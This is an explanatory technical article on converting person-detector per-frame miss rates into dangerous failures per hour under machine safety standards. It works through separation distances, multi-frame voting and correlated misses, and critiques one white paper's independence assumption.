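# Converting per-frame person-detector miss rates into dangerous failures per hour

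## What a per-frame miss rate and a failure rate per hour measure

A person detector is a program that finds people in camera images. Manufacturers want to use detectors instead of fences and light barriers, slowing or stopping robot arms and driverless vehicles when someone comes near. Developers test a detector on images in which human annotators have marked the people, and they report the share of those people it missed. This share is the per-frame miss rate, where a frame is one camera image together with the detector's output for it.

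Machine safety standards use an older measure, dangerous failures per hour of operation. They require a protective system to have fewer than one such failure in 100,000 hours for a moderate risk, and fewer than one in ten million hours for the most serious. Anyone who wants a camera to stop a machine therefore needs a failure rate per hour, but has a per-frame miss rate.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a detector that watches the space around a robot arm. The test set holds 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people, many of them deliberately hard to see, and the detector missed 1,897, or about 25%. The safety requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The paper compares the two figures in an inequality and finds that the raw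 miss rate is above the limit, then combines successive frames to get below it. But the miss rate is a proportion, so it can't be meaningfully compared with a rate per hour until it is related to hours of operation.

A per-frame miss rate and a frame rate are not enough to calculate dangerous failures per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If one person stood in view for the whole hour and the detector missed them in a quarter of the frames, it would produce 9,000 misses, possibly without any danger, because another image follows a tenth of a second later. In a hall that nobody enters, the same detector produces no misses. The conversion also depends on how long each person is visible, how many frames in a row the system can miss without danger, how often people come, and whether a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely. The published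 calculations differ most from the evidence on this last point.

### Scoring a detector

For each image, a detector outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network usually produces several overlapping boxes for the same person, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and discards those that overlap it heavily. The system ignores every box that scores below a confidence threshold that the developer chooses.

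Scoring also needs a rule for when a box counts as having found somebody. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, set out the usual one. They divide the area that the detected box and the annotated box share by the area that the two cover together. If this ratio, the intersection over union, exceeds 0.5, the person is a true positive (TP). An annotated person without a matching box is a false negative (FN), and a box without a matching person is a false positive. At threshold c the miss rate is

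MR(c) = FN(c) / (TP(c) + FN(c)).

Recall is the complement, 1 − MR(c), so a recall of 0.75 and a miss rate of 25% are the same result.

The matching rule is stricter than a stop function needs. Several datasets annotate the whole body, including hidden parts. If a pallet hides a worker from the waist down and the detector draws a perfect box around the visible half, the overlap ratio is about 0.5. The benchmark may well record a miss, although a machine that stops for any box would have stopped. In this respect, published miss rates are pessimistic for machinery.

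The choice of threshold matters far more. Lowering it recovers people whom the detector was unsure about, and lets in more coat stands and shadows as well. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities, at four thresholds each. Miss rates for three of the eight:

| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
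|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN (trained on pedestrians) | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet (trained on pedestrians) | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-X (general-purpose) | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |

The column for threshold 0 includes every box the network proposes, even noise, and no machine could run that way. The networks in a column also aren't strictly comparable, because a score of 0.5 from one may not mean the same as a score of 0.5 from another. Still, YOLOv12-X misses one pedestrian in eighteen or one in two depending on the threshold its user chooses, so a miss rate quoted without its threshold is of little use to a safety engineer.

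Pedestrian researchers get round the choice by averaging over it. They fix nine false-alarm levels between 0.01 and 1 false positive per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, find the threshold that gives each level, and take the geometric mean of the nine miss rates:

LAMR = exp( (1/9) · Σ ln MR(cᵢ) ).

The log-average miss rate, the figure in most benchmark tables, allows a fair ranking of detectors but doesn't give any detector's miss rate at a setting people would use in practice. Even the strictest of the nine false-positive levels it averages over, one false box per hundred images, means 360 false boxes an hour at ten images a second. Many of these would be repeat detections of the same object, so there would be fewer needless stops, but a factory that reacted to single frames would probably still have to set the threshold higher and accept more misses than the benchmark figure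 suggests.

Feifel and colleagues studied the opposite end of the range. They trained 44 detectors and found the threshold at which each missed the fewest clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, the distance an automated car needs to brake from 30 km/h. At that threshold, 37 of the 44 missed none of the 348 such people in the validation images, and the other seven each missed one (0.29%). Even the detector with the fewest false boxes then produced about one box unrelated to any pedestrian in every two images. They also chose each threshold on the same images they scored, which biases the miss rates downward, and zero misses among 348 people is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. Their work nevertheless shows that a large part of an ordinary miss rate can come from distant people in the background. The detectors that ranked best on the log-average miss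 rate were not always the best for people close by.

### Current miss rates

The most common benchmark is CityPersons, a set of street images from mostly German cities. Its standard "reasonable" subset includes only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with at least 65% of the body visible, and its "heavy" subset includes those with less of the body in view. *Pedestrian Detection based on Visible Guided Occlusion Handling* (Huang, Chiu and Su, 2025) reports log-average miss rates of 7.7% on the first and 32.0% on the second. These are one percentage point and about half a point lower than the rates it lists for F2DNet, a detector from 2022 (8.7% and 32.6%). A 2024 detector in the same table does better than the 2025 one on the heavy subset (27.1%) and slightly worse on the reasonable subset (8.3%). On the older Caltech dataset, the 2025 detector has two variants, and the one that does better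 on hidden people reaches 3.4% and 27.7%.

The gap is just as wide without the averaging. Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) found in *Occlusion for Free* that YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians in the KITTI driving dataset and 27% of largely hidden ones. Which part of the body is hidden also matters. At a threshold of 0.25, averaged over the eight detectors of Khoshkdahan and colleagues, a hidden hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points, a hidden shoulder, elbow or wrist by 12, and a hidden eye, ear or nose by 5. This is a problem for factories, where workbenches and pallets hide legs first. The same detectors had a miss rate about 7 points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people in mid-stride.

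*DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors small enough to run in real time on modest hardware, without filtering for "reasonable" pedestrians. Recall on CityPersons was only 0.50 to 0.53, so the detectors missed about half the annotated pedestrians. On CrowdHuman, a set of crowded scenes, recall was 0.66 to 0.71. Smaller networks and smaller input images explain some of the gap from the 7.7% miss rate reported by Huang and colleagues. The rest comes from counting pedestrians that the filter would have excluded.

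Camera position also has a large effect on the miss rate, which matters in industry because Kurzidem and colleagues, like many others, mount their cameras on the ceiling. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), which studies robots that navigate with the help of elevated cameras, reports that a YOLOv8 model found 43% of the annotated pedestrians in one scene and 26% in another. In six frames from a camera pointing almost straight down, the model found 9%. *Multi-View In-Cabin Monitoring System for Public Transport Vehicles* (2026) reports a miss rate of 18.8% for the recent YOLO26x with the best single camera, counting everyone aboard, even those not clearly visible to that camera.

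A detector's performance also depends on where it is used. Onyenweaku and colleagues tested a detector trained on KITTI, whose images come from German roads, on 350 street images from Lagos. Its average precision, a score that combines misses and false alarms, fell from 0.88 to 0.45. A detector trained on CityPersons reached 0.74 on the same Lagos images, so part of the drop came from the training data, and part perhaps from differences in how the annotators worked. None of these figures can replace a measurement in the hall where the machine will run.

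### Dangerous failures per hour

Safety engineers assess a whole safety function, which is the chain of camera, computer, software, wiring, relays and brakes that detects a person and brings the machine to a safe state. A demand is an event in which the chain must act. For a person detector, one demand is one encounter, meaning one person's approach to a hazard from the moment they become visible to the last moment when stopping still helps.

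IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, distinguishes modes of operation by how often a safety function is needed. In low-demand mode, demands come no more than once a year, as with an emergency valve in a chemical plant, and the measure is the PFD, the average probability that the function fails when a demand occurs. In high-demand mode, demands come more often than that. In continuous mode, the function itself keeps the machine safe at every moment, for instance by holding a robot arm below a set speed. The measure for both is the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. PFH originally abbreviated "probability of a dangerous failure per hour", according to the November 2025 final draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery*, Part 3, a technical report on calculating PFH. The report assumes at least one demand a year, which covers practically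 every machine with people around it.

An example shows why engineers need both measures. Suppose a device fails dangerously at a constant rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and each failure stays undetected until a technician's yearly check (every 8,760 hours). Failures occur on average halfway through the year, so the fraction of time the device is broken is roughly 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or 0.009. If demands are rare, the device misses about one in 114. If people approach every few minutes, someone arrives soon after the device breaks, so dangerous events begin about as often as the device breaks, 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, whether ten or a hundred people pass each hour.

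Standards sort PFH values into classes. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for machine controls, uses performance levels (PL) a to e. IEC 61508 and its machinery counterpart, IEC 62061, use safety integrity levels (SIL), of which only SIL 1 to 3 apply to machinery.

| PL | SIL | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | Upper limit as an average interval in nonstop operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
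| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

In low-demand mode, SIL 1, 2 and 3 instead require a PFD below 10⁻¹, 10⁻² and 10⁻³. The device above would therefore meet the SIL 2 limit as a rarely needed valve but only the SIL 1 limit as a machine guard. The PFH limit covers the whole safety-related system, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* notes, so a camera and its software may use up only part of it. Meeting the numerical limit is not enough, because the standards also set requirements for architecture, testing and software development.

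The share of people a detector misses for their whole approach is a probability per demand, which resembles a PFD. But the machines in question run in high-demand mode, where the requirement is a PFH. Converting one to the other requires knowing how many people come near the machine per hour.

### Equipment that breaks, and detectors that do not

More fundamentally, PFH describes a different kind of event from a per-frame miss rate. ISO's report calculates PFH with Markov models, in which a channel (one complete path from sensor to output) starts intact, fails at a constant rate, and becomes intact again when somebody repairs it. The failure rate is the inverse of the mean time to dangerous failure. ISO 13849-1 lets designers claim a mean time of at most 100 years for a channel in most architectures, which corresponds to 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. A single channel without self-tests can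 therefore reach PL c at best. To reach a higher level, designers add self-tests, which find the fault and stop the machine before anyone approaches, or a second channel, which is unlikely to fail during the same period.

PFH assumes that a fault persists. When a relay contact welds shut, everyone who approaches is unprotected until the repair. A detector may miss a kneeling worker and then detect a colleague who walks past a minute later, even though no component has failed. A hardware self-test would pass both before and after the miss. A second computer running the same network on the same image would miss the same worker, so duplicating the hardware does not prevent such misses. Their frequency also depends on traffic. Twice as many kneeling workers means about twice as many misses, whereas the PFH of a relay hardly changes.

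The ISO draft contains wording that supports either side of the dispute over whether a miss is a dangerous failure in the standards' sense. It describes PFH as the average frequency of unmet demands on the safety function, and a person who walks up to a moving robot unseen is plainly an unmet demand. However, its basic assumptions restrict the calculation to random hardware failures. They exclude systematic failures, which follow from a flaw in design or specification and which other clauses of ISO 13849-1 address through requirements on the development process. Kurzidem and colleagues count misses against the PFH limit, while the ISO calculation has no term for them.

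### Detection capability in sensor standards

Conventional protective sensors, such as light curtains and laser scanners, can also miss something while in working order, so their standards specify detection separately from failure. The IEC 61496 series covers these devices, and Part 3 deals with laser scanners, which sweep a beam across an area and measure the light that comes back. IEC (2008), an edition since withdrawn, expressed detection capability as an object size between 30 and 200 millimetres. According to IEC's (2025) published contents list, the current edition specifies the shape of the test pieces that a scanner must detect and the minimum reflectivity of materials, and examines how incandescent light interferes with detection. IEC lists the minimum probability of detection and the requirements for detecting faults as separate changes in that edition.

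These tests work because a scanner detects an object by the light the object returns, which depends on its size, reflectivity and distance. A dark cylinder can therefore stand in for a leg. Nobody has an equivalent test piece for a neural network that detects people, because such a piece would have to represent every posture, garment and partly hidden view.

IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification, suits camera systems better because it covers safety-related sensors for protecting people and isn't limited to one technology. According to the scope summary from BSI, the British standards body, its sensor performance classes follow the PL and SIL scheme of existing functional-safety standards. The summary also emphasizes the sensing function and the "dependability of the detection capability", and avoids any link to the device types of IEC 61496. The contents of the specification, *Safety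 of machinery – Safety-related sensors used for the protection of persons*, also separate performance class from detection capability. Performance class comes under hazard and risk analysis, while detection capability has its own clause in the design phase, with subclauses on object classes, physical properties and environmental influences. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), a draft listed under its Slovenian title, would turn the specification into a full standard.

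The same division appears in product data sheets. A Panasonic laser-scanner data sheet lists Type 3, PL d and SIL 2, which concern how the device behaves when something inside it breaks. It lists response time separately, from 80 milliseconds (2 scans) to 640 milliseconds (16 scans). Even a scanner's protection therefore depends on multiple scans of the same spot, and the machine keeps moving for another 40 milliseconds with each additional scan.

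## From one frame to one approaching person: time budget and independent frames

A detector that misses someone in one frame gets another chance in the next, provided the person is still far enough away for the machine to stop. The number of chances depends on where the person comes into view, how fast they walk, how long the machine takes to stop and the camera's frame rate. Machine designers can already account for walking speed and stopping time using ISO 13855, which specifies how far from a hazard a light curtain, scanner or similar device must stand. The third and current edition appeared on 21 November 2024, replacing the 2010 edition, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview with one of the sensor maker's standards specialists.

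### The separation distance

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety controls, gives the new edition's formula as

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z.

S is the separation distance, the minimum distance between the place where the device reacts and the hazard. K is the speed of the approaching person, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for hands and arms. If 2.0 m/s gives an S of more than half a metre, the designer may recalculate with 1.6 m/s, as long as S stays at half a metre or more. T is the overall response time, the sum of the time the sensor and controls need, the time the machine needs to come to rest, and a tolerance. Designers who measure T use the highest of ten measurements. D_DS is how far a body part can get past the device before the device reacts, for example a hand between two light beams. Z is an allowance for factors in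 the particular application, including measurement errors, reflections and brakes that lose strength.

These values assume ordinary movement. ISO excludes running, jumping and falling from the standard's scope and limits it to people aged 14 and over. The scope lists two kinds of camera device, those that use a reference pattern and those that use stereo vision, but not neural networks trained to recognize people. The formula still shows how much time a camera has to detect a person, because the sensor doesn't change how people walk or machines brake.

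The formula has no term for a person whom the device fails to detect. ISO defines the detection zone as the zone within which the equipment detects a specified test piece, so the calculation takes detection for granted once somebody is inside. A detector that sometimes misses people therefore needs room beyond S. If a person comes into view at distance D from the hazard and the camera takes f frames per second, the system has

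n = f × (D − S) / K

frames, rounded down, before the person reaches the last point at which stopping still helps.

### An illustrative robot cell

Suppose a robot arm works without a fence and a camera watches the floor around it. A person becomes visible 4 m from the hazard and walks straight towards it at 1.6 m/s. The system takes 0.7 s from detection to standstill, with 0.2 s for computing and switching and 0.5 s for stopping the arm, including tolerance. With D_DS and Z set to zero for simplicity, S is 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m. The person covers the 4 m in 2.5 s, and the system needs the last 0.7 s to stop. That leaves 1.8 s to detect them, or 18 frames at 10 frames per second. Suppose also that the per-frame miss rate is 5%, between the 3% that Onyenweaku and colleagues measured for fully visible pedestrians and their 27% for largely hidden ones.

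The times are realistic for current equipment. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei et al., 2026) describes a camera system that predicts where the joints of a person next to a robot will be. Its median processing time was 66 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a fast graphics card. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes a soldering robot that worked unfenced on a motor production line. A neural network monitored the surroundings through a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances in three dimensions. In one version, the monitor recalculated the required distance every 0.1 seconds.

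Some systems make no predictions during their first frames. The system built by Thumm and colleagues needs 50 frames before its first prediction, which takes 2 s at 25 images per second. By then, a person who came into view 4 m away would be 0.8 m from the hazard, too close for the stop to finish in time. The researchers assume that one person is present throughout, and leave the case of people entering and exiting to future work.

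Fairly small changes to the cell use up many of the 18 frames:

| Cell | Separation distance | Time left | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.12 m | 1.80 s | 18 |
| Response takes 1.0 s instead of 0.7 s | 1.60 m | 1.50 s | 15 |
| D_DS and Z add 0.8 m, roughly an outstretched arm | 1.92 m | 1.30 s | 13 |
| Driverless vehicle approaches the person at 1 m/s | 1.57 m | 0.93 s | 9 |
| Person runs at 3 m/s | 2.10 m | 0.63 s | 6 |
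| Person steps out from behind a pallet 2 m away | 1.12 m | 0.55 s | 5 |
| Person steps out 1.5 m away | 1.12 m | 0.24 s | 2 |

The camera's view affects the number of frames more than the machine's response time does. Making the arm respond 0.3 s slower removes three frames, while a badly placed stack of pallets removes 13 or more. A designer who wants more frames should probably start by moving the camera or the pallets.

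The vehicle row uses the 2024 edition's formula for moving hazards. Pilz gives the additional distance as

S_M = v₀ × T − (d/2) × t_m² + (a/2) × t²,

where v₀ is the machine's speed at the start, d its deceleration, t_m the braking time, a any acceleration still possible before the controls react, and t the controls' response time. A vehicle that travels at a steady 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² for half a second needs 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45 m, so S rises to 1.57 m. The vehicle also drives towards the person, and the gap closes at 2.6 m/s instead of 1.6. Together these two effects halve the number of frames.

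The budget can also shrink after installation. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a worked example starts from a required distance of about 1.9 m. When the response becomes 60 milliseconds slower, braking weakens to 1.2 m/s² and the allowance for sensor error grows by 10 cm, the required distance rises to about 2.86 m. The weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase. The slower response adds 0.156 m, which implies a closing speed of 2.6 m/s, the same as for the vehicle above. With a view of 4 m and 10 frames per second, the number of usable frames would fall from eight to four with no change to the detector. Payload, wear, floor surface and dirty sensors can all cause such changes, so an engineer should calculate the number of usable frames for the machine's worst possible braking.

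Robot arms that keep moving while a person approaches need a similar correction. The formula was in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share space with people, and according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218 moved it into a binding annex. Kim and colleagues use the specification's version, which adds the distance the person walks during reaction and stopping, the distance the robot travels during reaction, its braking distance, and margins for intrusion and position errors. During the factory run, however, they used fixed zones. The robot slowed to 70% of its speed when something entered a strip extending 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, and stopped when something entered the workspace inside it. A person at walking speed crosses that strip in 0.19 to 0.38 s, so a monitor that checks ten times a second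 can detect them there only one to three times. The researchers calculated that the slowed robot would hit a hand, arm or chest with less energy than the injury limits allow. They call the monitor a research prototype without safety certification.

### If frames fail independently

The system misses the whole encounter only if it misses the person in every one of the n frames. Writing M₁ for a miss in the first frame, M₂ for a miss in the second and so on, the probability is

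P(missed encounter) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × P(M₃ given M₁ and M₂) × …

This is true of any detector. Calling the frames independent means assuming that the earlier misses carry no information about the next frame. Each factor is then simply the per-frame miss rate p, and the product becomes

P(missed encounter) = pⁿ.

The miss rate doesn't have to be constant. If it falls as the person comes closer, the rates for each frame can be multiplied together, still assuming the frames are independent.

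For the robot cell, the probability of missing a person in all 18 frames is 0.05¹⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. No real machine is that reliable, and a broken relay or a dirty lens would be a more likely cause of an accident. With five frames, the formula gives 3 × 10⁻⁷, and with two it gives one in 400. The person behind the nearer pallet is therefore about 10²¹ times as likely to be missed as the person in plain view, and almost all of the danger comes from the few encounters with the shortest view.

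The formula's result also shrinks without limit as the frame rate rises. Doubling the rate to 20 frames per second squares the result, to about 10⁻⁴⁷, although the camera then sees the person every 8 cm instead of every 16 cm, in nearly the same posture and behind the same obstacles. Successive frames are strongly correlated, which is why *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* calculates its uncertainty from ten-second blocks of video rather than from single frames.

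### Requiring several detections

A machine that stops at a single detection also stops at every false one. Designers can filter out many false boxes by requiring m detections in n frames. With independent frames, the number of detections follows a binomial distribution, and the rule misses a person if fewer than m frames detect them:

P(miss) = Σ C(n, k) × (1 − p)ᵏ × pⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to m − 1.

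C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of n. For m = 1, only the k = 0 term remains, and the formula reduces to pⁿ. The probability of a false alarm has the same form, but a, the share of empty frames that contain a false box, replaces 1 − p, and the sum runs from k = m to n.

With three independent frames, p = 5% and a = 1%, a rule that accepts any single detection misses 0.01% of people and raises a false alarm in 3% of empty three-frame windows. Requiring two detections reduces false alarms to 0.03% but raises misses to 0.7%. Requiring all three reduces false alarms to one in a million windows but misses 14% of people, almost three times the single-frame rate.

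In the robot cell, the rule has several chances to succeed within the 18 frames. The next table gives the results when the computer reapplies the rule after each new frame, again assuming independent frames, 5% misses and 1% false boxes.

| Detections needed before stopping | Missed encounters | False stops per hour in an empty hall | Earliest added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 360 | none |
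| Two of any three successive frames | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7 | 0.1 s (0.16 m of walking) |
| Two in a row | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 | 0.1 s (0.16 m) |
| Four in a row | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0004 | 0.3 s (0.48 m) |
| Eight in a row | 5% | practically none | 0.7 s (1.12 m) |

A cell that stops 360 times an hour is useless, and requiring two detections almost solves the problem while adding a negligible number of misses. Requiring eight in a row removes the benefit of having 18 frames, since the system then misses as many encounters as it would with one frame. The figures in the false-stop column are probably too low. A welding spark produces one false box and disappears, but the network may mistake a coat stand for a person in every frame, and voting cannot filter that out.

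Laser scanners use the same kind of rule, called multiple sampling. An object must appear in a set number of consecutive scans before the scanner reacts, which keeps insects, weld sparks and dust from stopping the machine. SICK's *Six common mistakes when setting up safety laser scanners* (2020) recommends these settings for one of its models: two scans for stationary use in clean air, four on mobile machines and eight in dusty halls. For a vertical field that guards an entrance, SICK permits only two, because a person can walk through a thin curtain before the scanner completes a longer series. SICK also warns users to recalculate the minimum distance after every change. On the Panasonic scanner, going from 2 scans to 16 adds enough response time for a person to walk 90 cm.

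Requiring an unbroken run of good frames works for a scanner because it rarely misses an object that meets its specification. It doesn't work for a neural network with a 5% miss rate. Thumm and colleagues met this problem while designing a system that needs 50 valid poses in a row and rejects images too unlike its training data. They calculated that if it rejected 5% of images, 92.3% of all predictions would fail, which is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, the independent-frames formula for a rule of 50 out of 50. They therefore fill the gaps with earlier predictions and require only three valid images in a row before accepting a new one. Their measurements on recorded movements show that the calculation was too pessimistic. At least one of the last three images was invalid 12.6% of the time, and at least one of the last 50 was invalid 16.6% of the time. If rejections were independent, the first figure would imply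 about 89% for the second. These are rejected images rather than missed people, but they come in clusters, which helps a rule that needs an unbroken run of good frames and hurts one that needs only a single good frame.

Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, a paper from a 2021 conference, apply two-out-of-three voting to pedestrian detection in automated cars. They take the average precision of a detector called FSSD, 90.2%, as the probability that it detects a person in one frame. Three independent frames then give

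0.902³ + 3 × 0.902² × 0.098 = 0.973,

and the detection rate rises from 90.2% to 97.3%. The arithmetic is correct, but neither input is safe to use. Average precision mixes misses with false alarms, so it isn't the share of people that the detector finds at any particular threshold. The assumption of independence is even harder to defend. Si and colleagues quote a speed of 65.8 frames per second for the same detector on smaller images, and at that speed the first and third frames are 30 milliseconds apart. A pedestrian walks about 5 cm in that time.

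Even under the paper's own assumptions, the vote leaves 2.7% of people undetected in each group of three frames, whereas stopping for any single detection would leave 0.1%. Si and colleagues suggest evaluating detectors separately on people 10 to 20 m and 30 to 50 m away, because they put the braking distance at 10 m from 30 km/h and 29 m from 50 km/h. They don't calculate how many groups of three frames a car captures before it must brake, and without that number the 97.3% can't be converted into a probability of missing a pedestrian.

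### Nine frames and a limit per hour

Kurzidem and colleagues use pⁿ to bring their detector's miss rate of about 25% below the upper limit of PL b, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They look for the smallest n that satisfies

0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵.

Eight frames give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high, and nine give 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. The paper concludes that combining nine consecutive frames meets the requirement with the existing detector, provided the samples are statistically independent.

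The left side of the inequality is the probability of missing a person in all nine frames of one window, so the hourly rate depends on how many windows an hour contains. At an assumed 30 frames per second, an hour has 108,000 frames, or 12,000 windows of nine. If someone is always in view, the expected number of completely missed windows is 12,000 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.05 per hour. This is one every 20 hours, roughly 5,000 times the limit. Nine misses in a row can also begin in the middle of a window, and counting runs that start at any frame raises the figure to about 0.33 per hour.

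Assuming that someone in the hall is always in view is harsh, and most of the missed windows would hurt nobody, because the person is standing at a bench or walking away. The opposite assumption is that each encounter offers exactly one window of nine frames. The 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ is then a probability per demand, and the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour permits about two and a half encounters an hour. The same measurement can thus meet the PL b limit or exceed it several thousandfold, depending on how many windows per hour count as demands, which the inequality doesn't include.

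Thumm and colleagues do include the time. They estimate dangerous failures per hour by multiplying the number of control cycles in an hour, the probability that the person's true position lies outside the predicted region, and the probability that such an error leads to contact with the robot. The robot checks its movement every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour, and they put the probability of a wrong prediction at no more than 1.3%. To estimate the probability of contact, they replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot, and four resulted in an undetected contact. With statistical margins, the product is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just inside the limit for PL d.

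That result holds for a person who is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour and moves like the people in the recordings. Thumm and colleagues reduced their sample size to allow for the overlap between successive predictions. They also point out that the figure alone isn't enough to claim a performance level, because their system has a single channel without redundancy. But the result is in the right units, and they report the two factors that Kurzidem and colleagues leave out, so readers can check them.

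If the frames are independent, at most eight extra frames would correct the unit error, even though it exceeds three orders of magnitude. Each additional frame divides the probability of a missed window by four, so using 15 frames instead of nine would bring the count of missed windows below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Counting misses that start at any frame, 17 frames would be enough. At 30 frames per second, 17 frames take 0.57 s, in which a person walks 0.9 m at 1.6 m/s, the speed Kurzidem and colleagues use in their description of the workplace. A camera with a view of several metres could probably accommodate that distance.

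The kind of aggregation matters more. The value of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ applies only if one detection in nine frames is enough to stop the robot. This rule filters out no false alarms, because it is the same as stopping at the first detection. "Aggregating nine frames" could also mean a majority vote, but a system that required five detections out of nine would miss a person in 5% of windows, about 12,000 times as often.

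The Fraunhofer team's own findings contradict the independence condition. The team explains independence as the absence of systematic errors, but describes three groups of systematic errors in the same detector. It can miss people behind boxes they are carrying, people in unusual postures, such as bending down to tie a shoe, and people whose clothing hides their shape, such as a fire protection suit. Nine frames last only 0.3 s at 30 frames per second, while tying a shoe takes much longer and a protective suit stays on for the whole shift, so the same error can affect all nine frames.

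The team plans to handle these cases with three ceiling cameras at different angles and with conventional motion detection for people the network doesn't recognize. Both are sensible, but the calculation includes neither, and a motion detector has little to detect when a worker kneels without moving. Because the test set is deliberately difficult, the 25% miss rate is an average over people the detector finds almost every time and people it may hardly ever find. Nine frames may give barely a better chance than one of detecting a worker in a full protective suit.

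## What happens when misses in successive frames are correlated

Two detectors with the same per-frame miss rate can perform very differently over several frames. Suppose detector A misses each person in 1% of frames, independently from frame to frame, while detector B finds 99 people out of 100 in every frame and never finds the hundredth. Both have a 1% miss rate on a large test set. The probability of missing a randomly chosen person in nine frames in a row is 0.01⁹, or 10⁻¹⁸, for A and 10⁻² for B.

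Real detectors probably fall between A and B, and there is reason to expect them to be closer to B. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign, and points out that a trained network is deterministic, so the same image always gives the same output, right or wrong. The randomness has to come from the images, and two images of a kneeling worker taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same. Small changes in light, posture and camera noise can still turn a miss into a detection, but nobody can work out how often from the miss rate alone.

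### Some people are harder to detect than others

Suppose each person has a personal miss rate p that stays the same throughout the encounter and that, given p, the frames are independent. The probability that the system misses a randomly chosen person in all n frames is then the average of pⁿ over everyone. A benchmark supplies only the average of p, and raising that average to the power n gives too low a result unless everyone has the same miss rate. The curve of pⁿ bends upwards, so people with high miss rates add more to the average than people with low ones take away. This is a case of Jensen's inequality:

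average of pⁿ ≥ (average of p)ⁿ.

For two frames, the difference between the two sides is exactly the variance of the miss rates.

The error from assuming independent frames depends mostly on the people who are hardest to detect. In the robot cell, the 5% average miss rate could come from 11 people in 12 having a 3% miss rate and one in 12 having a 27% miss rate, the rates that Onyenweaku and colleagues measured for fully visible and largely hidden pedestrians. The probability of missing a person in all 18 frames would then be 5 × 10⁻¹², which is more than a trillion times the 4 × 10⁻²⁴ for independent frames but still negligible. Over five frames, it would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is too high to neglect in a busy hall.

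The error becomes much larger when some people have miss rates close to 1. Statisticians often describe such a spread with a beta distribution, which has two shape parameters, a and b. The mean miss rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between misses in any two frames of the same person is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The probability of n misses in a row, known as the beta-binomial model, is

a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

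Each factor is the probability of another miss given that the detector has missed the person in every earlier frame. For the Fraunhofer detector's mean miss rate of 0.2518 and an assumed correlation of 0.3, a is 0.588 and b is 1.746. The probability of a miss is 25% in the first frame, and after that it rises to 48% in the second, 60% in the third and 83% in the ninth, because each miss makes it more likely that the person is hard to detect. The product of the nine factors is 1.4%, compared with four in a million for independent frames. In this model, the detector misses 37% of people in fewer than one frame in ten and 0.9% of people in more than nine frames in ten. That 0.9% of people accounts for about a third of the windows in which the detector misses someone in all nine frames.

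The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, since Kurzidem and colleagues don't report one. Other values give the following results for the same mean miss rate:

| Correlation between two frames of the same person | Missed in all 9 frames | Missed in all 18 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.01 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
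| 0.3 | 1.4% | 0.46% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 3.2% |

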